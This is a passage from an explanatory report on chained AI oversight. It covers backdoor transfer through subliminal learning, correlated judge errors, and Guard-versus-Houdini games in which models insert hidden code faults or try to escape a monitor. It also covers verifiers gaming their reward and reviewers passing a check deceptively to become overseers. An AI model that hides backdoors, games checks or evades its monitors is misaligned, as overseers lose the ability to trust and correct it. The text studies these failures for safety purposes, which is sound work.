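4. They train a "student", which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the rest.
5. They test whether the student now has the trait.

Student models often pick up their teacher's traits. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central result, but the strength of the effect depended on the trait, the task and the model, and Ministral showed essentially no effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the trait disappears when the student's standing instructions differ between training and testing. Much of the signal seems to lie in a few places where teachers with different traits would have written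 different things, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that hiding these places from the student mostly prevents the transfer.

Researchers disagree about whether transfer requires the two models to share a base. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers didn't pass between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that didn't share initial weights, training data, size or architecture. Its experiments used models that hadn't yet had chat training, which may explain some of the difference. Using a different base model is still a sensible precaution, but auditors can't rely on it to prevent transfer.

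A preference for owls is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also mentions studies in which backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) were passed on in the same way. So if B helped generate C's training data, C might have acquired some of B's flaws, including ones that B can't recognise. The auditors should ask which models generated or filtered the training data for B, C and any AI tools the auditors use.

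### Varying the models, data and methods

Developers can reply that shared errors are a reason to choose more varied overseers. The evidence supports them on one point, that a model shouldn't check its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Lu and colleagues also found that when a model from another family did the checking, results improved less the more similar the two models' solutions were.

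Overseers from different companies still share many errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the three Gemini models. Kohli found that pairs from the same family were only 0.05 more correlated than other pairs. When he kept only the best judge from each family, the panel fell from the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes to 1.9. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

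The largest reduction came from mixing strong and weak models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. The weak models make many more mistakes, though, so we need the formula for unequal error rates *m*₁ and *m*₂:

P(both wrong) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

Suppose a strong judge is wrong 8% of the time, and people examine every case where a second judge disagrees with it. If the second judge is equally strong and the two judges' errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.56, the second catches 40% of the first's mistakes, and people have to examine 6.5% of all cases. A weak judge that is wrong 34% of the time, with *r* = 0.07, catches 55% of the first's mistakes, but people have to examine 35% of all cases. The weak judge is worth adding only if people have time to examine the extra false alarms.

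There is less evidence about varying data and methods. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, summarise earlier work on models trained to score answers. Panels did better when their members differed before this training than when they differed only in the training itself, but in both cases all the members shared some errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with automated judges built to make decisions and found that their errors were also correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the mistakes that one decision model made with high confidence. Shared training might explain this, but so might marking instructions that left out conventions the human markers followed.

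Different overseers can also fail together because they receive the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) tested panels in which two of three reviewers had to agree. When a fault affected the observations all three relied on, the panel's failure rate on unsafe tasks rose from 0.4% to 99.6%. So if B and the auditors both read C's own log, separate sources of evidence would protect them against a false log, but choosing a different model for B would not.

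### Estimating the correlation from known answers

The auditors can estimate *r* with the same kind of test they used for B's miss rate. They collect faulty programs whose faults somebody else has established, and have both B and the auditors' own team review them separately. Suppose that there are 400 programs, and that each side misses 40, including 15 that both miss. Then *m* is 0.1, P(both miss) is 15/400 = 0.0375, and

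*r* = (0.0375 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.31.

How precisely we can estimate *r* depends more on the number of misses than on the number of programs. Here the auditors repeated 15 of B's 40 misses, or 37.5%, but with so few misses the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 53%. If we treat the miss rates as exact, the plausible range for *r* is about 0.16 to 0.48. Kohli's estimate became stable after about 200 questions, but his judges were wrong on about a third of them. Better overseers make fewer mistakes, so auditors need more test cases to find out whether those mistakes overlap.

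The test should use faults like those that matter in practice, because the correlation may be low for simple programming errors and high for subtle flaws in research. It must also use only cases that neither side has seen.

### When nobody knows the answers

Much of the work that advanced AI might do has no independent list of faults. If the auditors judge for themselves which programs are faulty, they can't find the faults that they and B both miss, and their audit will favour reviewers that share their blind spots.

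Suppose there are 1,000 faulty programs, and the auditors and B each miss 100 of them. If *r* = 0.3, they miss 37 of the same programs. The auditors recognise 900 programs as faulty and see that B missed 63 of these, so they estimate its miss rate at 7% instead of the true 10%. They believe the other 100 are sound, so they record B's 63 correct rejections as false alarms and its 37 wrong approvals as correct. A reviewer with exactly the same blind spots as the auditors would appear to have a miss rate of zero.

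Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect an error common to all the judges by comparing their scores alone. If every judge overrates C by ten points, the scores are exactly what they would be if C were ten points better and every judge were right. Treating a stronger model's verdicts as the correct answers doesn't solve this, because that model's own errors look just like an error that all the other judges share. Two references with unrelated errors would help, and Afrin and Shihab find it most credible that the errors are unrelated when the references work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate model.

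A panel can become less reliable even as the correlation between its votes falls. Hossain and colleagues altered the recorded answers in one dataset to imitate a weakness affecting only some of the judges. As the share of altered answers rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. This made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

Even without known answers, the auditors know that two overseers can't both miss an error more often than the better one does. If tests on similar work found miss rates of 10% and 15%, the chance that both miss is at most 10%. The auditors can't claim a lower figure, so in the worst case the weaker overseer adds no protection.

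## Compare the chain with experiments on AI overseers

There is little operating experience to show how well real chains work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. Most experiments cover a single level, in which a model judges some work and people check its verdicts. A few have more levels. For each of these, we can ask whether the researchers compared the final result with known answers, and whether a model that had passed one check then carried out the next. If no model did both, the researchers assumed that trust transfers rather than testing it.

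### Games between Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the most detailed attempt to put numbers on nested scalable oversight. They treat each check as a game in which a "Guard", usually the weaker model, tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting around its oversight. They rate the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, then

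P(Guard wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, about 91% when it is 400 points ahead, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Each model has a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and two ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Engels and colleagues calculated the game ratings from matches between 14 models, all of them old by now. There were four games:

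- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to find the one secret killer among them (the Houdini).
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program that only a particular input triggers, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

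Engels and colleagues expect the relationship between a model's general rating and its game rating to have three stages. Models that are too weak to play gain nothing from being slightly more capable. Above some level, their game rating rises linearly with their general rating. Once they play perfectly, extra capability no longer helps. They found all three stages in a simple counting game.

Oversight depends on which side improves faster with general capability. In Mafia, both sides improved, but Guards improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved while Houdinis hardly changed. Houdinis improved faster only in Backdoor Code. They did so because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, but those faults were no harder to detect than the working faults of weaker models.

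### From one game to a whole chain

Engels and colleagues model a chain by dividing the capability gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini into equal steps. At each step, a Guard plays a slightly more capable Houdini, and the next Guard is as capable as that Houdini. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They calculate this for chains of 1 to 20 steps and keep the highest chance.

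The formula is simplest when Guards and Houdinis each gain one game point for every general point. Let *L* be a Guard's lead over an equally capable Houdini, *G* the total gap in general rating and *n* the number of steps. The Houdini at each step is *G*/*n* points more capable than the Guard, so the Guard's lead shrinks to *L* − *G*/*n*, and

P(chain succeeds) = [1/(1 + 10^(−(*L* − *G*/*n*)/400))]ⁿ.

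For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Guard's lead at equal capability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

Dividing the gap into smaller steps makes each check easier but requires more checks. Adding steps helps only if the Guard has an advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and then only up to a point. With a larger gap of 1,200 points and a Guard lead of 800, replacing a single check with a chain of seven raises the success rate from 9% to 83%. The discounting formulas, in which every extra link reduces trust, therefore leave out the main reason for building such a chain, that each overseer has an easier job.

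Using the lines fitted to their four games, Engels and colleagues estimate the following success rates at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Each percentage is the calculated probability that the Guards win every game in the best chain when the final Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. Nobody ran these chains. The general ratings of the 14 models ranged only from 1103 to 1377, so the calculation for a 400-point gap also extends the fitted lines beyond the data.

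The percentages are roughly a catch rate for the whole chain, because the researchers instructed every Houdini to work against the Guard. To estimate how likely an approved model is to be sound, auditors would also need to know how common sound models are and what share of them the chain approves. A judge who picks a side at random already wins Debate half the time, so the figure for that game is also less encouraging than it looks. A research institute's summary of Engels and colleagues' paper nonetheless says that "Debate looks workable".

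Even a much better chain could fail if a developer used it often. Engels and colleagues point out that the risk accumulates when a developer repeats the process and any failure is permanent. If a chain succeeded 90% of the time, it would more likely than not fail at least once in seven uses.

### Whether a model that passes can oversee the next one

The calculation assumes that once the Guard wins one game, the Houdini it beat can serve as a trusted Guard in the next. Engels and colleagues didn't test this assumption, because they simulated only single steps. In their matches, models played Guard or Houdini as instructed, and losing as Houdini didn't make a model a better or more loyal Guard.

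A win for the Guard also doesn't establish that the other model is trustworthy. If a Guard finds a hidden fault in a program, it has good evidence that the program's author is not trustworthy. Somebody would then have to correct the author and show that the correction worked, but the game includes neither step. Even a model that behaves well might be a poor judge of others, since functional trust is not referral trust.

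We can estimate what happens if the assumption is only partly true. Suppose that each model that passes has a probability *t* of being a reliable overseer at the next step, and that the chain fails if any of them isn't. A chain of *n* steps has *n* − 1 handovers, so we multiply its chance of success by *t*ⁿ⁻¹. For the gap of 1,200 points and the lead of 800, the results are:

| Chance that a model that passes is a reliable overseer | Best number of steps | Chance that the chain succeeds |
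|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 83% |
| 95% | 4 | 69% |
| 90% | 3 | 61% |
| 50% | 2 | 29% |

A chain can therefore still beat a single check (9%) when handovers are unreliable. But the best chain is much shorter than the original formula suggests, so developers who rely on it would add steps that make their chain worse. With *t* at 90%, the seven-step chain would succeed only 44% of the time.

This estimate assumes that the handovers are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps could depend on each other, which could make errors build up or shrink. Shared errors are one reason to expect such dependence.

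### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, did run several levels of review and compare the results with known answers. They wanted to know whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, as checking an answer is often easier than finding it. They recruited 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, and used 64 multiple-choice questions for each task:

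1. Two people answer a question and explain their reasoning.
2. Two critics each read both answers and give their own answer, with reasons.
3. Two second-level critics read everything so far and do the same.
4. A third-level critic reads all of this and gives a final answer.

The third-level critic's answer uses seven pieces of work, so it should be better than one person's answer even if the levels themselves add nothing. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took about the same effort, such as a vote among seven people who answered separately.

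| Level | English, average accuracy | English, majority vote | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 49.1% | 57.0% | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| Critiques | 58.1% | 63.3% | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Second-level critiques | 60.9% | 63.0% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Third-level critiques | 67.2% | 67.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% |

In mathematics, third-level critics did 27 percentage points better than people answering alone, but only 8 points better than a vote among seven such people. They beat a vote among second-level critics by less than 3 points, or about two questions out of 64. On three other tasks, which stopped at the second level, second-level critics beat a vote among first-level critics that took the same effort by between 0 and 2.6 points. More review helped, but much of the gain came from having more people work on each question.

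Wen and colleagues then had people judge AI-written answers and critiques on questions that were too hard for most participants. Working alone, the participants scored 44% in mathematics and 34% in English. When they reviewed answers from Qwen2.5-72B, the stronger of two models, they scored 69% and 67%. But further levels helped less than they had among people. Accuracy was lower at the third level than at the second in three of the four combinations of model and subject. In mathematics with the stronger model, for example, it fell from 70% to 66%.

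The researchers also removed questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong, so the results don't show whether people can catch mistakes that a model makes consistently.

AI critics did even worse. In a test of two other models reviewing their own work, critics were usually right when both inputs from the level below were right, but rarely corrected the mistake when both were wrong. In that case, first-level critics gave the right answer 13.6% of the time for one model and 1.1% for the other, and third-level critics did so 2.7% and 1.3% of the time.

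These experiments test whether extra levels of review produce better answers. They don't test whether trust transfers, because nobody at one level approves the critics at the next. In the human experiment, the critics at every level came from the same group of people, and doing well at one level didn't qualify anyone for the next.

### Training each model with the one before

In bootstrapping, a model does take over the overseer's job, though as a teacher and not a reviewer. The best-known early test is by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They wanted to know how much of the stronger model's ability would survive. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure as

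performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak)/(strong ceiling − weak).

The "strong ceiling" is how well the stronger model does when trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, its student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the weak model and the ceiling.

Students nearly always did better than their teachers. But on chess puzzles, students with very small teachers did little better than those teachers. Burns and colleagues therefore split the training into three smaller steps, using two models of intermediate size, with each model training the next. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas it had levelled off with direct training. The same method brought only small gains on language tasks, and none when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues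 concluded that this simple method would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

The chain worked in chess because a student doesn't copy all its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of them, but larger students copied fewer. A student trained on unlimited examples, however, could learn to imitate its teacher perfectly, mistakes included. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the number of examples, or some other shared resource, must be large enough for the student to learn what the teacher knows but too small for it to learn the teacher's errors.

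Later results are mixed. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) studied strong models that misbehave in cases their weak supervisor doesn't understand. Adding an intermediate model consistently reduced the misbehavior somewhat, perhaps because the intermediate model understood some of those cases. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the intermediate step in training GPT-4o mini. This partly protected the stronger model's accuracy, but the weak model's labels still reduced it too much.

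*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the most successful recent version, adds a filter. It trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether a given label was right, then kept only the labels with the highest predicted chance of being right. On tests of general knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 87.1% when trained on filtered labels from a teacher that scored 52.6%, compared with 87.0% when trained on correct labels. Using each student trained this way as the next teacher led to further gains, and the chain did better than training the largest student directly from the weakest teacher.

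However, the filter has to learn from examples with known answers, so this chain relies on more than the models' outputs. The filter also became less accurate when the researchers applied it to a different kind of task, such as moving from multiple-choice questions to chess. Auditors who use such a filter have to check which kinds of task it works on, as they would for any other overseer.

Bootstrapping experiments come closer than Engels and colleagues' games to testing a handover, because the same model is first a student and then a teacher, and the researchers measure the last student against correct answers. But they test only whether skill survives the handover. No overseer decides whether a student is fit to teach, so a student that would have failed such a check still goes on to the next round.

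### Judges of judges

Researchers usually evaluate a judge model by comparing its verdicts with people's, which they call meta-evaluation. In *RAVEL* (2026), for example, a judge of written texts agreed with human preferences 88% to 92% of the time, but agreement fell to between 72% and 82% when the researchers removed parts of the judge's instructions. Such figures are weak evidence of how the same judge would perform under other conditions. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found in *The Progress Illusion* that every judge they tested agreed poorly with people when the systems being compared were close in ability. Developers often need to make such comparisons, because successive versions of a model tend to be similar. *Know Thy Judge* reports that changes in writing style alone can shift a measure of a safety judge's performance by up to 0.24.

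Another model can evaluate the judge in place of a human. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this approach, concludes that stacking such layers has limited value because the models share biases and the upper layers mostly check judgements for consistency rather than truth.

The most complete working example comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model for writing proofs, which they trained with two levels of checking:

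1. Experts scored a set of proofs, and a verifier model learned to predict their scores.
2. The verifier could earn full marks by giving a faulty proof the right score while inventing faults that weren't there. So experts also scored the verifier's explanations, and a "meta-verifier" learned to predict those scores.
3. The researchers trained the verifier again, this time rewarding it only if the meta-verifier also approved of its explanations.
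4. The verifier's scores then served as the reward for a model that wrote proofs.

The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's own scores. But the verifier had just been trained to raise those ratings. As with Roxanne's petrol gauge, this kind of rise would appear even if the verifier had only learned which flaws the meta-verifier misses.

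Better evidence comes from the end of the chain, where experts marked the finished proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on a university competition, where the best human score was 90. These results test the last system directly and show that a chain with two levels of AI checking can produce excellent work, but they don't isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

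In the last two rounds of training, the models took over all the marking from the experts. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic marks agreed well with expert judgement. But their procedure marks a proof as correct if no verifier finds a genuine fault, so if every copy of the verifier overlooks the same mistake, the faulty proof becomes a training example of a correct one. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) avoids this because its meta-verifier marks other verifiers strictly against experts' annotations and is instructed not to judge the proof itself.

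Fixed human annotations can also go out of date. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that as developers build judge models into their products, the products drift towards whatever the judges recognise. A judge's agreement with an old set of human ratings then no longer shows how it rates current systems, so people have to take part in every round of evaluation.

An extra level of review can do harm. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) measured how often a reviewer with the power to change an agent's decisions corrected wrong ones and how often it overturned right ones. The rates varied substantially between two models and two kinds of task. Giving the reviewer an explicit list of permitted actions stopped one model from overturning any right decisions, but that model then also missed useful corrections. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared teams of AI agents with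 and without a manager that could send work back. Reports from the managed teams contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could", and each time a manager returned a report, its clarity score was 0.14 points lower on average. The managed teams' first drafts were no different from the other teams' reports, which suggests that the revisions were the cause.

What a reviewer sees can also affect its judgement. In 4,551 judgements on whether work complied with a set of rules, *Beyond Accuracy* found that long, elaborate records of how the work was done made some AI overseers confidently reject correct work, but didn't make overseers miss more errors. If B sends such a record to another AI overseer, that overseer could reject a sound model because of how B presented its evidence.

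### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measures whether an overseer approved at one level remains reliable as an overseer at the next. To measure this, researchers would need candidate reviewers whose quality they could establish independently. B would approve some and reject the others, and both groups would then review models with known faults. If the approved reviewers missed 10% of the unsound models and the rejected ones missed 40%, B's approval would be useful evidence of how well someone reviews. If both groups missed 25%, B's approval would not help identify better reviewers, even if B was good at spotting faults in ordinary work.

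Such a result would supply figures we have so far had to invent, including the value of *t* in the handover table. But a study of a single handover would not show whether *t* stays the same as models become more capable, and *t* must stay high at every step of a chain that leads to much stronger systems.

The candidates would also have to include some that were trying to pass B's check. Engels and colleagues told their models to act deceptively, which they consider less realistic than training them to do so. The critics in Wen and colleagues' study and the students in the bootstrapping experiments were not told to deceive anyone. Nested oversight most needs to handle a reviewer that behaves well during B's check in order to become the next overseer, and these experiments don't estimate how often such a reviewer would succeed.

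## Add the checks and records that a chain lacks

No experiment has yet shown how well trust survives a handover, so anyone who has to rely on C needs evidence that doesn't depend on the handovers having worked. The auditors can grade some of C's work themselves, ask B for its evidence, plant known faults in the work B reviews, or have somebody accept liability if C fails.

### Grade a random sample of approved work

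Suppose C is already writing programs, and B approves or rejects each one. The auditors draw 300 approved programs at random, examine them and find no faults. If a share *p* of all approved programs were faulty, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

At *p* = 1% this is 4.9%, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of approved programs are faulty. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of *n* programs supports a fault rate below 3/*n*, so the auditors would need about 3,000 programs to support a rate below 0.1%. If they found one fault in the 300, they could claim only a rate below 1.6%.

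This measures what C's users care about without needing the base rate, B's miss rate or any assumption about how B's reliability bears on C. If the auditors had tested B on tasks that were too easy, or if C had learned to satisfy B, they would find more faults in the sample than they expected from the chain. But the auditors have to draw the programs at random, and neither B nor C should know in advance which ones they will pick. The programs must also be largely independent. Three hundred files from a single project may all share one design fault, so they give the auditors much less information than 300 separate programs would.

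Checking the sample mainly requires skilled labour. At half a day per program, 300 programs take 150 working days. C's independent research runs for months, so checking 300 samples of it is not feasible, and ten samples without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%.

The 1% figure also holds only if the auditors notice every fault. In the earlier example where their misses had a correlation of 0.3 with B's, they caught 63% of the faults B had missed. A clean sample of 300 would then support a rate below 1.6%. The sample provides no evidence about any kind of fault the auditors never notice.

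Sampling is also likely to miss rare disasters. If one program in 10,000 is catastrophically faulty, a sample of 300 will contain no such programs 97% of the time, yet a model that writes 100,000 programs a year will produce about ten of them. The result also applies only to the version of C that the auditors sampled, under the conditions in which it was working.

### How the US inspects its auditors

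American audit oversight is a chain in which somebody does go back and check. Investors rely on accounting firms to audit companies' accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) re-examines some of the audits that the firms have signed. It published its latest results for the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these shares of inspected audits with serious deficiencies:

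| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | 2025 | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| EY | 64 | 5% | 28% | 37% |
| PwC | 64 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| KPMG | 64 | 13% | 20% | 26% |
| BDO | 29 | 34% | 60% | 86% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 33% | 48% | 54% |

For the first four firms together, known as the Big Four, the rate was 8%, down from 20% in 2024.

A deficiency of this kind means the firm didn't have enough appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. In the terms used here, its trust in the accounts wasn't warranted, even if the accounts were correct. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books and see only what the auditor kept and what the company published. So the inspectors grade B's work, while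 auditors who open C's programs grade C's work.

The PCAOB warns that the audits it selects are not a representative sample, so the rates don't describe audits in general. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, inspectors picked 48 mainly for their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics picked the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48 picked mainly for risk.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a tenth of a firm's audits are risky and that 20% of those are deficient, compared with 2% of the rest. The firm's true deficiency rate is 3.8%, but a sample of 48 risky audits and 12 random ones would have a rate of about 17% on average. Inspections can also understate the rate, because inspectors read only parts of each audit and can miss deficiencies elsewhere in it.

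The 12 random audits avoid the first problem, but there are too few. Finding no deficiencies in 12 audits is evidence only that the rate is below 22%. Inspectors also found none in the 12 they picked at random in 2024. If nothing relevant changed between the years, the 24 together are evidence that the rate is below 12%. Auditors of an AI system can use risky cases to look for faults, but they should report the random cases separately and include enough of them for a useful estimate.

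A falling rate also doesn't prove that audits have improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone explains the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8%. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post suggests that the PCAOB may have become laxer. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget, and firms can privately ask the board to change draft findings. The post calls this explanation speculative because the process is confidential.

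The Big Four's rate was also low in 2020, at 12% according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), but it had risen to 26% by 2022.

The overseer at the top of a chain can therefore change its standard without anyone below it or outside the chain noticing. To check for this, the auditors' managers could add some unlabelled old cases to each year's sample. If inspectors now pass cases that they failed three years ago, the standard has fallen. Publishing draft findings beside the final ones would also show who asked for changes.

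### Ask for the evidence behind a verdict

When the auditors can grade only a little of C's work, they still depend on B's judgement, but they can ask for B's evidence as well as its verdict. They might then find problems that the verdict alone would hide. For example, B might have tested only short programs, accepted C's own log as proof, or rejected nine earlier versions.

Auditors also need to know where each piece of evidence came from. Jøsang wants reviewers to report only what they learned first-hand and to forward anyone else's report unaltered. If a second reviewer instead approves C only because B did, auditors who treat the two approvals as independent will expect about 1 in 360 approved models to be unsound, when the true figure is still 1 in 39.

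Jøsang allows an exception when a system divides each party's influence by the number of recommendations it makes. Google's PageRank does this with links between web pages, so a page can't gain influence by linking to more pages.

Reading the evidence takes time, and B's owner may want to keep it private. A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes help with privacy, because it lets one party prove that it carried out a computation correctly on some data without revealing the data. B could use one to prove that C's program passed every test in a particular set, though the proof wouldn't show that the tests were good.

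B could also invent results. The auditors can guard against this by having B sign a list of all its results before they choose some at random to repeat. If 5% of the results are false, repeating 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false result. This works only for tests that the auditors can repeat, and it won't reveal whether B left out unfavourable results unless B had to register its tests beforehand.

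### Plant faults that the auditors already know about

A random sample of approved work may contain too few faults to show what B tends to miss. If 1 in 39 approved programs is faulty, a sample of 300 will include about eight faulty ones. The auditors can create as many test cases as they need by planting faults. If they hide 400 faulty programs in B's ordinary work and B approves 40, its miss rate on such programs is probably between 7% and 13%. They can also work out the rate for each kind of fault. They should count B's wrong rejections of sound programs too, because a reviewer that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

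Planted faults can also help the auditors estimate how many real ones remain, but the estimate can be far off if planted faults are easier or harder to find than real ones. Suppose B catches 90% of the planted faults and finds 36 real ones in the same work. If B also catches 90% of the real faults, there were about 36/0.9 = 40, so about four remain. But if B catches only 40% of the real faults, there were about 90, and about 54 remain.

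Making realistic faults therefore takes the most effort. The auditors must also record every planted program so that none reaches a user, and keep the faults out of B's training data. If B can recognise the planted faults, its test results could be as misleading as the announced inspections of the breast implant factory.

Auditors can't plant a fault that nobody has thought of. Reusing real faults that once got past a reviewer helps a little, because the auditors didn't have to imagine them. Using reviewers from different model families may also help, though as we saw, they still share many errors. Neither measure covers a kind of fault that every overseer has missed so far.

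### Make each party underwrite the next

B's owner may have little reason to care whether B is right. One remedy is to make it pay when C fails. Clarke, Christianson and Xiao (2013), in *Trust\**, build a whole chain from such guarantees as a replacement for transitive trust. Applied to our example, it would work like this:

1. A customer wants to use C but doesn't know its developer. The customer does trust the company that runs B, and that company trusts the developer.
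2. B's company guarantees to the customer that C will do its job, and agrees to pay a fixed sum, called a forfeit, if it doesn't.
3. The developer gives B's company a similar guarantee and pays it a commission for taking the risk.
4. If C fails, B's company must pay the customer, whether or not the developer pays B's company.

The customer then has trust\* in the developer. One party has trust\* in another across a single link if it trusts the other either to provide the service or to pay the forfeit. Because every guarantee is between neighbours who already trust each other, the chain can have any number of links. Christianson, who denies that ordinary trust is transitive, calls trust\* "genuinely transitive". The customer needs to trust only B's company to pay, and can judge that directly.

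However, Clarke and colleagues note that a guarantor may believe the other party can't provide the service at all, but will always pay the forfeit. A guarantee can therefore give a customer good reason to use C without giving any reason to think that C is sound, which is the conclusion the auditors wanted. In Jøsang's terms, a guarantee supports decision trust but not reliability trust.

The price of the guarantee may be more informative. If B's company promises $1 million and thinks C has a 2% chance of failing, it must charge at least $20,000 to break even, assuming it expects to recover nothing from the developer. A price of $200,000 would be a warning about C. A low price is reassuring only if the company has examined C carefully and could afford to pay the $1 million.

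The terms also affect the guarantor's incentives. If the developer owes B's company a larger forfeit than the company owes the customer, the company profits when C fails. An overseer should never be in that position. Clarke and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which the guarantor, like an insurer, earns a commission instead of a forfeit, so it has an incentive to prevent failures.

Somebody also has to establish that C failed. The scheme has no universal referee, so a customer could make false claims. The guarantor's main defence is to raise its prices or refuse to deal with that customer again. That may be enough for unwanted email, one of the original applications, where each forfeit is tiny. With an AI system that does research, the parties might argue for years about whether a conclusion was wrong, and nobody pays for a fault that is never discovered.

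Compensation works only for losses that money can repair. If C caused $1 trillion of damage and B's company had assets of $10 billion, the guarantee would cover at most 1% of the loss. Liability would also give the company too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it has. Many customers might also rely on the same model and claim at once, so a guarantor that could pay any one of them might be unable to pay them all. If C caused deaths or permanently escaped human control, no payment would undo the harm. For tasks with that risk, the auditors have to stop C before it acts.

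### Signed reports and responsibility among AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind framework from February 2026, combines several of these measures. In it, B sends A a signed report on C. If C's work later turns out to be faulty, the signature prevents B from denying that it vouched for C. But B can sign a false or careless report as easily as a true one. Even if a third party certified B's monitoring, as the framework suggests, A would still need to check some samples of C's work directly.

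The framework's wider worry is that responsibility disappears in a long chain. Each agent carries out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top can pass through every agent without one of them questioning it. Its proposals include the following:

- Agents should delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If nobody can, they should divide it into smaller tasks until somebody can.
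- Each contract should state how the parties will verify the work and what penalty follows a breach.
- An agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part.
- If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system should cancel its permissions all along the chain.
- Agents should question an ambiguous request or ask a person about it, even if no rule forbids it.

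*Intelligent AI Delegation* also notes that an agent may be good at a task without being able to judge which other agents are good at it. Such an agent would need an outside verifier's approval before delegating. This rule applies the distinction between functional and referral trust to permissions.

Limiting permissions is probably the most useful of these measures when trust in C is weak, because it reduces the damage C can do even if we have misjudged it. It also reduces the useful work C can do. In the framework, the response to a failed task also depends on whether its effects can be undone. If they can, the system may give the task to another agent. If the task is critical and its effects are irreversible, the system should stop or ask a person to intervene.

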